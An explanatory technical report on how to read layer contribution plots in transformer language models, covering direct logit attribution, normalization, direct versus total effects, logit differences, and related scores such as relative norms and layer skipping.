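# Reading Layer Contribution Plots in Transformers as Evidence of Causal Importance

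## What a layer contribution plot shows and what readers infer from it

A layer contribution plot is a bar chart that splits one output score of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, into a part for the model's input vector and a part for each of its layers. The bars add up to the score. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, use these plots to see which parts of a model push a prediction up or down. The tallest bars are often those for the input vector and the last layers, and readers often conclude that these parts matter most to the prediction. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what a bar measures, which depends on how a transformer builds its output.

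### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector called the token's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 model, which the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT* examined, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, embeddings of 1,600 numbers each, and 48 layers.

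Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text. It has several heads that work in parallel, each forming a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP (or "feed-forward") sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

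Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. It adds its output to that vector, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer "reads" from it through a linear map and "writes" to it by addition. If *e* stands for the embedding, *a* for an attention output and *m* for an MLP output, the stream after the last of *L* layers is a plain sum:

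$$x_{\text{final}} = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + \dots + a_L + m_L$$

The final normalization divides this vector by a measure of its size (in many recent models, the root mean square of its entries) and rescales each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit would leave them unchanged. Many studies therefore track a logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate token minus that of another.

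Because the unembedding is linear, analysts can apply it to each term of the sum separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the prediction this way in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, as a sum in which every component has its own direct contribution to the logits. The only obstacle is normalization, because its divisor depends on all the terms at once. Analysts usually freeze the scale, which means they keep the divisor at its value from the unmodified run and treat it as a constant. This procedure is called direct logit attribution, and each bar in the plot shows one of the resulting numbers.

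### The capital of France in gemma-2b

Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, published a plot of this kind for gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. The prompt was "The capital city of France is", and the model correctly ranked "Paris" as the most likely next token. Gemma-2b has 18 layers, so a chart with one bar per sublayer has 37 positions: the embedding, then attention and MLP for each layer in turn. Nguyễn drew the contributions for nine candidate answers, Paris and eight other capitals from Moscow to Tokyo. (He calls each sublayer a "layer", so his "next layer" after the embedding is the first attention sublayer.)

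The chart has a large positive bar at the embedding, an equally large negative bar at the first attention sublayer, and large bars of both signs in the last layers. Nguyễn comments that these signals likely mean the layers "play key roles" in the model's predictions. He tentatively attributes the first two bars to gemma-2b's use of the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

He then compares the bars of the nine cities with one another, which is more discriminating than looking for tall bars, and finds that the attention output of layer 15 favours Paris over the rest by a clear margin. He splits that output by head and source token, and traces most of the effect to head 6, which carries it from the position of "France". He then splits it again and finds that the largest part of what head 6 carries from that position comes from the embedding of "France" itself. To check whether the head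 applies a general rule, he uses the linear map from this path on the embeddings of eight other countries, and it maps them to their own capitals too.

The tall bar marked "Embed" measures how much the embedding of "is" adds to the logit of "Paris", because the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, and "is" is the last token of the prompt. The embedding of "France" is at another position and has no bar in the chart. Any effect it has on the answer is included in the bars for attention sublayers, mainly that of layer 15, according to Nguyễn. The height of the "Embed" bar is therefore not evidence that the model gets "Paris" directly from the country's name, though readers can easily take it that way.

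### What "key role" can mean

The phrase covers at least three questions, and a contribution plot answers only one of them.

Each bar shows how much a component writes toward a token, measured from a single vector in a single run. The bar is a net figure, so a short one can come from a layer that writes a good deal both toward and against the token. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the bars of an ordinary plot into finer features. In one of its examples, the final layer contributes only +0.7 logits. Features for verifying and checking contribute +3.5 logits, but other features, including ones for "assume" and related verbs, cancel most of that.

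One can also ask how much the output would change if the component were different. In the ordinary sense, a component is a cause of the output if changing it would have changed the output. A single run isn't enough to measure that change, so researchers have to alter the component, run the rest of the model again and compare the outputs.

One can also ask where the model computes the answer. For the capital of France, that might be the embedding of "France", if the country's vector already encodes its capital in an easily extracted form, as Nguyễn suspects. It might be head 6 of layer 15, which extracts the capital, or the earlier components that cause that head to attend to "France". Because this question is about a chain of steps, one number per component may not settle it at all.

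*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyses a behaviour of GPT-2 small in which the three differ. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The heads that write the correct name into the output are in the tenth and eleventh layers, and they copy whichever name they attend to. They attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and direct their attention away from it. If "working out the answer" means rejecting the repeated name, that work is largely done before the copying heads write anything, and the heads that do it are important because of their effect on later heads.

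### Direct, indirect and total effect

Causal analysis has terms for this difference. The relevant diagram has three nodes: an earlier component A, a later component B, and the output, such as the logit of "Paris". One arrow runs from A straight to the output, because A's vector stays in the residual stream and the unembedding acts on it at the end. Another runs from A to B, because B takes the residual stream as its input, and a third runs from B to the output.

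Now alter A, for example by replacing its vector with zeros.

- The **total effect** is the change in the logit when B is free to respond to the altered stream.
- The **direct effect** is the change when B's output stays fixed at its original value, so that only the first arrow carries anything.
- The **indirect effect** is the change that reaches the logit only by way of B: the output still receives A's original vector, while B receives the altered one.

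In a real transformer, B stands for every later component that A can influence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) formalizes all three definitions and shows how a bar relates to them. With the normalization scale frozen, the logit is linear in the component outputs, so zeroing a component while holding all others fixed lowers the logit by exactly the height of its bar, which is therefore a direct effect. Replacing a component's output and letting later components respond measures its total effect. From here on, causal importance means the size of that total effect for a particular intervention, output measure and set of prompts.

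A component's bar can be much smaller than its total effect on the logit. Suppose A writes +1 toward "Paris", and B writes +4 toward "Paris" when A's vector is present and nothing when it is absent. The plot has a bar of 1 for A and a bar of 4 for B. Zeroing B lowers the logit by 4, but zeroing A lowers it by 5 because B then writes nothing, so A has the larger effect despite its smaller bar. The bars add up to the logit of 5, while the total effects add up to 9 because B's contribution is counted for both components. The bars add up only because the logit is a sum of what each component writes, so this doesn't show that each bar is that component's share of the causation. A bar can also be larger than the total effect. If B instead writes −1 when A's vector is present and nothing when it is absent, A has a bar of 1 but no total effect.

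McGrath and colleagues found a pattern like the first one in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and altered each attention and MLP sublayer at the last position of the prompt. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct. The study covers one model and one kind of prompt, but the late-layer pattern has a structural cause that applies to any transformer. The closer a component is to the output, the fewer routes it has to the output besides the direct one, which the bar measures.

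Papers differ in how they use "indirect effect", which can mislead a reader who moves between them. Wendler's short technical note *Direct logit attribution* (2024) splits the logits into what one attention head writes and what all the subsequent computation writes, and labels the two terms "direct" and "indirect" effect. The second term includes everything later components write, even what they would have written without the head. Finding the head's own indirect effect requires altering the head and measuring how that term changes. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) works with changes, and calculates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. This gives the same number as the definition above when component outputs simply add, as they do under a frozen scale.

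The other difference goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied gender bias in language models. The researchers change the input text and treat the component as a mediator, a node through which the effect of that change may pass. "Indirect effect" means the part of the text's influence that passes through the component, and "direct effect" means the part that bypasses it. A late head that writes the answer into the output would have a high indirect effect in this sense, but a high direct effect in the sense used for contribution plots.

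### Where the method comes from

*interpreting GPT*, a blog post by nostalgebraist, popularized reading a transformer's intermediate vectors with the model's own unembedding. Its technique, the logit lens, applies the final unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the top-ranked tokens. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and the guesses then approached the final prediction, often well before the last layer. The post includes the caveat that the activations probably hold other information that logits over tokens do not reveal, which applies equally to contribution plots. Because the logit lens reads the running total in the residual stream, it does not by itself show what each component contributed. In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook that looked at the attention and MLP sublayers separately.

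Elhage and colleagues argued that, because the residual stream is only a sum, it is more natural to follow each term to the logits than to study the stream itself. They worked with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs, and computed a "logit effect" for single heads, which is essentially what a bar in a contribution plot shows. Their best-known finding, the induction head, is also an early example of what this number leaves out. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came next. It can do this only because a head in the layer below has already marked each position with the token before it. The induction head's logit effect is easy to see, but the lower head's logit effect does not include its contribution through the induction head's attention pattern.

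Circuit studies, which try to identify all the components behind one behaviour, began using the decomposition in 2022. Wang and colleagues projected the outputs of attention heads onto the unembedding vectors of the two names in the prompt, to check that the copying heads write the name they attend to. They had found those heads with an intervention called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the replacement reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. Later MLPs could still respond, so this "direct effect" includes a little more than a bar in a layer contribution plot does. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect. Wang and colleagues worked backward from these to the 26 heads of the finished circuit.

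The method is now routine, and *IG-Lens* (2026) mentions it as a standard function of software such as TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research. Some papers also intervene on the model. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, replaces each sublayer's output with its average and measures the loss of accuracy. A careful version of the inference from a tall bar to an important component appears in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 (the rank is a whole number that mathematicians assign to each curve). Across 50 trained models, the layer-1 MLP has a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the layer-0 MLP and 7.5 times that of a single attention head. The paper concludes that the layer-1 MLP "dominates" and goes on to examine its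 neurons one by one. The contributions are a reasonable basis for choosing what to examine next, but they would be weak grounds for setting the layer-0 MLP aside, because any effect it has through layer 1 appears in the bars of layer 1.

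## Computing the direct contribution of each layer

Direct logit attribution requires one run of the model. The analyst picks a position in the text and a target token, records the vectors that the embedding and each sublayer add to the residual stream at that position, and projects each one onto the target token's unembedding direction.

### The procedure

The position is usually the last one in the prompt, as in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026). Chat models need more care because their prompts should include a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer chat model, often uses a word that the prompt has forbidden, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The first version of the paper left the template out of its prompts, and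 Rana reran all the experiments after correcting this and several other errors.

The target must be a single token, but words often don't correspond to one token. A vocabulary may hold separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space, each with its own logit, and tokenizers split rarer words into pieces. Rana uses the first token of the forbidden word. Of the 2,500 prompts, only 1,071 have a target whose preferred spelling is a single token. For the rest, the bars show the contribution to the first piece of a word, which other words may share.

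The analyst also has to choose which token to compute contributions for. McGrath and colleagues used the token the model ranked highest, while *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* uses the correct answer. When the model gets a prompt wrong, the two methods use different tokens and produce different plots.

Now let $c_0$ be the embedding, $c_1$ to $c_{2L}$ the outputs of the sublayers, and $h$ their sum, the final residual stream. In a model with RMSNorm, the kind of normalization that divides by a root mean square, the direct contribution of component $i$ to the logit of token $y$ is

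$$\text{DC}_i(y) = \frac{\gamma \odot c_i}{\sigma(h)} \cdot w_y$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the final normalization, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\sigma(h)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $h$, and $w_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. Only $c_i$ differs between components, so an analyst can combine $\gamma$, $\sigma(h)$ and $w_y$ into one vector and take its dot product with each recorded output (37 in total for gemma-2b).

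GPT-2 uses LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and adds a learned bias vector $\beta$ at the end. Subtracting a mean is a linear operation, so the analyst can apply it to each $c_i$ separately, and $\sigma(h)$ becomes the standard deviation of the entries. The bias vector comes from no layer at all. It adds $\beta \cdot w_y$ to the logit, and if the unembedding has a bias $b_y$ of its own, that comes on top:

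$$z_y = \sum_{i=0}^{2L} \text{DC}_i(y) + \beta \cdot w_y + b_y$$

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* uses a model with layer normalization, but its formula for each layer's contribution omits the mean subtraction and the bias terms. The paper says the contributions "approximately" reconstruct the logit. Including those terms makes the reconstruction exact except for rounding.

Comparing the sum with the model's own logit is the standard check. It catches a missing bias, a missing sublayer, or an embedding bar that leaves out the position embedding, which GPT-2 adds to the token's vector before the first layer. Rana runs this check and also tests whether normalizing the final stream once and unembedding it reproduces the model's output. The second test would have exposed another error in the paper's first version, which applied the final normalization twice at the last layer.

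Rana runs both checks in 32-bit arithmetic. The main experiments used a 16-bit format, in which the probability of the same next token varied by a median of 0.003 and at most 0.18, depending on which prompts the model processed in the same batch. At that precision, rounding alone may make the sum differ from the logit. A matching sum shows only that the plot omits nothing. The sum would also match if the analyst had plotted the wrong token, as long as they compared it with that token's logit.

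### What freezing the scale assumes

Freezing the scale does not change the result for the unmodified run, because the divisor $\sigma(h)$ is a known number and dividing every term by it gives exactly the vector the model computed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a case study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, makes this point and describes the trick as widely applied.

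A bar equals the amount the logit would lose without the component only if the normalization divisor stays the same when the component is removed. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of two identical vectors from two components, so each component's bar is half the logit. Subtracting one vector halves both the stream and the divisor, so the logit does not change. Freezing the divisor leaves out any effect a component has by making the stream longer or shorter.

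Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far this matters. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they compared the bar with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output $c$ from the final stream and recomputed the divisor:

$$\text{LN}(h) \cdot w_y - \text{LN}(h - c) \cdot w_y$$

Over 1,000 sequences, the average gap between the two numbers was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model with LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning, the gap was zero. The 49% applies to single heads in a small model, and it does not measure how often the order of the bars would change. Still, a gap this large is a reason to state in the plot's caption that the scale was frozen.

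Some descriptions omit the normalization, including the formula in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* and Wendler's short derivation. Leaving out the divisor multiplies every bar in a single prompt's plot by the same number, so the plot keeps its shape, but an average over prompts gives more weight to those whose final residual stream has a large norm. Leaving out $\gamma$ can change the shape, because $\gamma$ weights some entries of the vector more heavily than others.

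### A toy model with three layers

A model small enough to work by hand shows how much the remaining choices matter. Its vocabulary has two words, "Paris" and "London", and its residual stream has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the final scale is fixed at 1. The logits are

$$z_{\text{Paris}} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_{\text{London}} = x_1 - x_2$$

The components follow four rules:

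- The embedding writes (10, 0).
- Layer 1 writes (−0.9 $x_1$, 0).
- Layer 2 writes (0, 2) if $x_1$ is positive, and nothing otherwise.
- Layer 3 writes (3, −$x_2$/4) if $x_1$ is positive, and nothing otherwise.

Each layer uses the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that it receives. Layer 1 receives (10, 0) and writes (−9, 0), which leaves (1, 0). Since $x_1$ is still positive, layer 2 writes (0, 2), and the stream becomes (1, 2). Layer 3 then writes (3, −0.5), so the final stream is (4, 1.5).

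| Component | Writes | Stream afterwards | Bar for Paris | Bar for London | Bar for Paris minus London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (−9, 0) | (1, 0) | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | (3, −0.5) | (4, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Sum | | (4, 1.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the plot for the Paris logit, the embedding and layer 1 have the largest bars, at 10 and −9, much like the start of the gemma-2b chart. In the plot for the difference between the Paris and London logits, both bars are zero. Layer 3 changes sign between the two plots because it raises the Paris logit by 2.5 and the London logit by 3.5. Both plots describe the same run, and the bars in each sum to the correct total.

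### One logit, a centred logit or a difference

The embedding and layer 1 drop out of the difference because they write only to $x_1$, which raises or lowers both logits by the same amount. The softmax ignores such a shift. If a component adds $k$ to every logit, the probability of token $i$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_i + k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{z_i}}{e^k \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

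which is what it was before. The bars of 10 and −9 are accurate as contributions to the Paris logit, but neither vector, taken as a term in the final sum, favours either answer. They may still matter for what later layers do. In the toy model, layers 2 and 3 write nothing unless $x_1$ is positive, and only an intervention on the embedding would bring that out.

A plot of a single logit cannot show whether a layer raised the logit of one word or of all words. Rana's results likely include an example. On prompts where the model obeyed the instruction but would almost certainly have given the forbidden word without it, the last layer adds about 8.5 to that word's logit. Yet when Rana reads out the forbidden word's probability layer by layer, it peaks around layer 25 in the successful cases and then falls, ending at 0.22 on these prompts. The last layer probably raised the logits of other words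 by more. The two measurements are not exactly comparable, because the layer-by-layer reading divides by the size of the stream at each depth rather than at the end. Even so, a reader who saw only the single-logit plot would conclude that the last layer pushed strongly toward disobedience in runs where the model obeyed.

McGrath and colleagues centre the logits, which removes the common shift. They subtract from each logit the average over the whole vocabulary, and do the same to each layer's contribution. This replaces $w_y$ in the formula with $w_y - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average unembedding vector. A centred logit is the average difference between the target's logit and the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In the toy model, the centred bars for Paris are 0, 0, 2 and −0.5, each half the corresponding bar for the difference.

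Centring and taking a difference are equivalent when the vocabulary has only two words, but they can give different results in a real vocabulary. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logits of nine capital cities, including Paris and London, and nothing to the other tokens in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. The average over all 50,257 tokens rises by about 0.0005, so the centred bar for Paris is still almost exactly 3, while the bar for Paris minus London is 0. The centred plot shows that the component helped to establish that the answer is a capital, and the difference plot shows that it did nothing to settle which one.

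The choice of output should therefore depend on the claim. The logit difference is the right output for explaining why the model predicts "Paris" rather than "London". Its bars have a direct meaning, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the toy model, the difference of 3 makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "London". However, the plot depends on the alternative chosen. A plot against "London" can hide a layer that separates "Paris" from "Lyon", or one that makes the model name a city. Plotting several differences, or adding a centred plot, will show whether a result depends on the alternative.

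None of these outputs gives contributions to the probability itself. *IG-Lens* raises this as an objection to the method, since the softmax is strongly nonlinear. In the toy model, layer 2's bar of 4 raises the probability of Paris from 50% to 98%, and layer 3's bar of −1 then lowers it to 95%. If the −1 had come first, it would have lowered the probability by 23 percentage points instead of 3. A bar's effect on the probability depends on the order in which one adds the bars, so the bars alone do not support a statement such as "layer 3 reduces the probability by 3 points."

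### Layers, sublayers and smaller parts

Every bar is a dot product with the same vector, so the analyst can merge or split bars without changing their sum. For example, merging the toy model's embedding and layer 1 replaces bars of 10 and −9 with a single bar of 1, which removes the most prominent feature of the Paris plot.

Rana's last layer shows what sublayers add. The following are the average contributions to the forbidden word's logit with the instruction in place, on the prompts with the strongest pull toward that word.

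| Outcome | Attention | MLP | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Model used the word (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

In a plot with one bar per layer, the last layer's contribution to the word's logit is 3.2 higher in the failures than in the other group. Splitting that bar into attention and MLP shows that the MLP accounts for 2.8 of the 3.2 logits. Attention lowers the word's logit in both groups, but by less in the failures. Without the instruction, the contributions are nearly identical in the two groups, so the gap depends on the instruction and isn't just a difference between the two sets of questions.

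The bar for an attention sublayer can be split into one term for each head and source position, because each head adds up weighted vectors from several positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* computes all these terms and sums them within two groups of input tokens to compare how much each group contributes to the next token's logit through attention. If the attention sublayer has an output bias, as in GPT-2, the bias needs its own term because it belongs to no head. An MLP's bar can be split similarly into one term for each neuron.

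A plot that divides the model more finely can have more tall bars, some of which only cancel others. Whether a component ranks among the largest depends on how finely the analyst has divided the rest of the model. A layer may have the tallest bar in a chart of layers while none of its heads or neurons stands out in a chart of heads and neurons.

### Increments and running totals

A bar chart of contributions shows the amount each component adds. A similar plot shows the running total after each layer, and the two are easy to confuse because both have depth on the horizontal axis and logits on the vertical axis. In the toy model, the contributions to the Paris logit are 10, −9, 2 and 2.5, and the running totals are 10, 1, 3 and 5.5. Someone who mistook the running totals for contributions would credit layer 1 with +1, although it contributed −9.

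The logit lens gives a running total of the layers' contributions, while each bar shows the contribution of a single layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the difference between where the answer "becomes visible" and which components write it. Subtracting each lens reading from the next doesn't usually reproduce the bars, because the lens normalizes the residual stream afresh at each depth, whereas every bar uses the divisor from the end of the model. To get running totals that match the bars, an analyst has to use that final divisor at every depth.

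Rana shows both kinds of plot for the same prompts. In the lens plot, the probability of the forbidden word is near zero through layer 21, and the obedient runs separate from the others in layers 22 to 27. The increments show that the attention and MLP sublayers have opposing effects in those last layers, which a running total at the end of each layer cannot reveal. Where the lens plot stays flat for many layers, the early layers may still have written vectors that cancel or that the final unembedding does not yet map to this word.

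In the TransformerLens library, one function returns the accumulated stream for the logit lens and another projects any vectors the user supplies. The documentation, in TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache*, demonstrates the second function on the attention layers of a small example. The code finds the largest positive direct contribution and stores its position in a variable called `most_important_component_idx`. It would choose a contribution of +2 over one of −9, so the variable name could mislead users who copy the example.

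### One prompt or an average

Most published plots average each layer's contribution over many prompts. The average bars still add up to the average logit (apart from the bias terms), but they can hide large differences between prompts. A layer that contributes +3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half has an average of zero, the same as a layer that contributes nothing on any prompt. McGrath and colleagues draw a thin line for every prompt behind the average, so readers can see whether a low average comes from small contributions or from large ones of opposite sign.

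Sometimes the cancellation comes from how the analyst defined the output. Suppose the prompts are like those Wang and colleagues used, and the right name is "Mary" in half of them and "John" in the other half. If the output is defined as Mary minus John, a head that always writes the right name has a positive bar on the first half and a negative one on the second. These roughly cancel in the average, so the head appears to contribute nothing. Defining the output as the right name minus the wrong one solves the problem.

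In other cases the model itself does different things on different prompts. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* trains two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, and the model has to infer which from four worked examples in the prompt. In networks that saw mostly last-symbol copying early in training, the second layer's attention sublayer contributes to the answer mainly on first-symbol prompts, and the MLP after it mainly on last-symbol prompts. An average over both tasks would have shown two middling bars and hidden this difference. In networks that saw an equal mix from the start, the same attention sublayer contributes strongly on both tasks and the MLP hardly at all. The study could distinguish the two kinds of network because it plotted each task separately.

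Averaging the absolute values, as the study of elliptic curves did across its 50 models, keeps a component visible when its sign varies. But the bars then no longer show whether a component raises or lowers the token's logit, and they no longer add up to the logit. Two components that cancel each other on every prompt will both look large.

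## Other layer scores that are also called contributions

Papers also use the phrase "layer contribution" for quantities other than the bars of direct logit attribution. Some measure the length of the vector a layer adds to the residual stream, some its direction, and some a change in probability. These scores can differ widely for the same run, as they do for the three-layer toy model above:

| Layer | Bar for Paris minus London | Length relative to the stream | Cosine with the stream | Change in probability of Paris |
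|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | +48 points |
| 3 | −1 | 1.36 | +0.29 | −3 points |

Layer 1 contributes nothing to the logit difference, yet its output vector is 0.9 times as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. A chart of any of these columns could be titled "contribution per layer", so the axis label and formula matter more than the title.

### The length and direction of a layer's output

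Let $h_l$ be the residual stream that enters layer $l$, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP sublayers. The relative norm of the layer is

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It answers the question of how much the layer changes the stream. The formula contains no target token, so the plot is the same for "Paris" as for "London". The bars don't sum to anything useful, because each has its own denominator and the lengths of vectors that point in different directions do not add up.

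A short vector can strongly affect the answer if it points in the right direction. Suppose the stream in the toy model is (100, 0.5), which gives "Paris" a lead of 1 logit and a probability of 73%. A layer that writes (0, 2) has a relative norm of only 2%, but it raises the lead to 5 logits and the probability to 99%. A layer that writes (50, 0) has a relative norm of 50% but doesn't change the lead or the probability.

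Depth also affects the score. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that in an untrained model every sublayer's output has the same expected length, because each sublayer normalizes its input. The residual stream grows with every addition, so later layers start training with smaller relative norms. Training can compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training runs use weight decay, which discourages large weights. We should therefore expect the score to decline somewhat with depth, whatever the layers compute.

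The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream measures direction and disregards length:

$$\frac{(a_l + m_l) \cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert \, \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and these bars have no meaningful sum either. It is meant to show whether the layer adds to what the stream already holds or removes some of it. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing features, a positive value as strengthening them, and zero as writing something new. Layer 1 of the toy model, with a cosine of −1, is a clear case of erasing because it removes nine tenths of what the embedding wrote.

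They attach two caveats to this reading. The simple interpretation may fail if a model stores more features than the stream has dimensions, because features then share directions. Also, if a layer writes a new feature while it strengthens or erases an old one, the new feature doesn't show up in the cosine. A related problem is that the cosine gives only the net result when a layer strengthens one feature and erases another. Layer 3 of the toy model strengthens $x_1$ and erases a quarter of $x_2$, but its cosine is +0.29. Erasure can also leave the cosine close to zero when the erased vector is a small part of the stream. For example, a layer that writes (0, −2) into a stream of (100, 2) removes the second entry completely, but its cosine is about −0.02.

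### Small norms and large effects in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues computed both scores for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on ten random grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. The relative norms were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a stretch, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and it turned positive at about the depth where the norms dropped.

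On the norms alone, most of the second half would seem to matter little. To test this, the researchers skipped one layer at a time, passing the stream on as though the layer had written nothing, and let all later layers respond. For every later layer $l$ they measured the relative change in its output,

$$\frac{\lVert (a_l + m_l) - (\bar a_l + \bar m_l) \rVert}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}$$

where the bars over $a_l$ and $m_l$ mark values from the altered run. They also measured the change in the model's output probabilities. In both cases they took the maximum over positions and prompts, because some late layers might be needed only rarely.

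Skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half did, but it changed the predicted probabilities about as much. A small norm therefore did not mean a small effect on the prediction.

A second version of the experiment measured effects on future tokens separately from effects on the current one. The researchers skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the positions after it. Layers in the second half then had hardly any effect on later computation, except for a few at the very top, and they affected future predictions far less than first-half layers did. Consistent with this, the logit lens's predictions move toward the model's final ones from around the halfway point, and its five top-ranked tokens increasingly match the model's. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half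 mostly refines the prediction for the current token, with each layer working largely independently of the others.

In this report's terms, skipping a layer measures its total effect. The result resembles what McGrath and colleagues found on factual prompts, where very late layers acted almost entirely through the direct route. But the maximum reflects only the position where skipping a layer did the most damage, so the late layers may matter much less for a typical token. The measure of influence on later layers is also a ratio of lengths, so a small value does not rule out a change that matters to the logits.

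The smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, gave similar results. The 8B and 14B models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series showed the same pattern less strongly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers had smaller relative norms than the late ones, and they seemed to work independently until about layer 40, where a single layer collected most of the information from earlier positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the layer-skipping test to seven families of protein models, which are transformers trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation at other positions. In one family, ESM3, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. The drop in influence near the middle is therefore common, but stacking layers does not always produce it.

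### Changes in probability between layers

Some plots show how much the logit lens reading changes from one layer to the next. If $p(h)$ is the logit lens probability of the target token for a stream $h$, the score for layer $l$ is $p(h_{l+1}) - p(h_l)$. The scores sum to the final probability minus the first reading. They show at what depth the token becomes readable with the model's own unembedding.

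The bars of direct logit attribution cannot answer this question because, as the toy model showed, a bar's effect on the probability depends on the order in which one adds the bars. With two candidate tokens and a logit difference of $\Delta$, the probability of the first token is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\Delta} = p(1-p)$$

The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference is 0.25 when the two tokens have equal logits and about 0.018 when the first leads by 4, so the same small change in the logit difference changes the probability about 14 times as much when the logits are equal. Splitting the probability into a sum of layer contributions therefore requires choosing an order in which to add the layers.

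*IG-Lens*, published in June 2026, follows the order of the layers. It draws a straight line from the stream before a layer to the stream after it and adds up the gradient of $p$ along the way:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla p\big(h_l + \alpha(h_{l+1} - h_l)\big) \cdot (h_{l+1} - h_l)\, d\alpha = p(h_{l+1}) - p(h_l)$$

The two sides are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding the terms for successive layers cancels the intermediate readings and leaves the final probability minus the starting one. (The starting point is an average vector over the sequence instead of the token's embedding.) Because $p$ includes both the softmax and the normalization, the scale doesn't need to be frozen. But each term is the difference between two successive logit lens readings, and the default implementation computes it without gradients.

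The paper's example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answering "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", with terms for layers 12 to 16. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi". Layer 15 adds 0.70 to the probability of "H", and layer 16 adds 0.59 to that of "anoi". For the word "capital", layer 12 has a term of 0.96, but this is not the contribution of layer 12 alone. Layer 12 is the first layer in the chosen set, so its term covers everything between the baseline and layer 12. Including more layers would divide the 0.96 among them.

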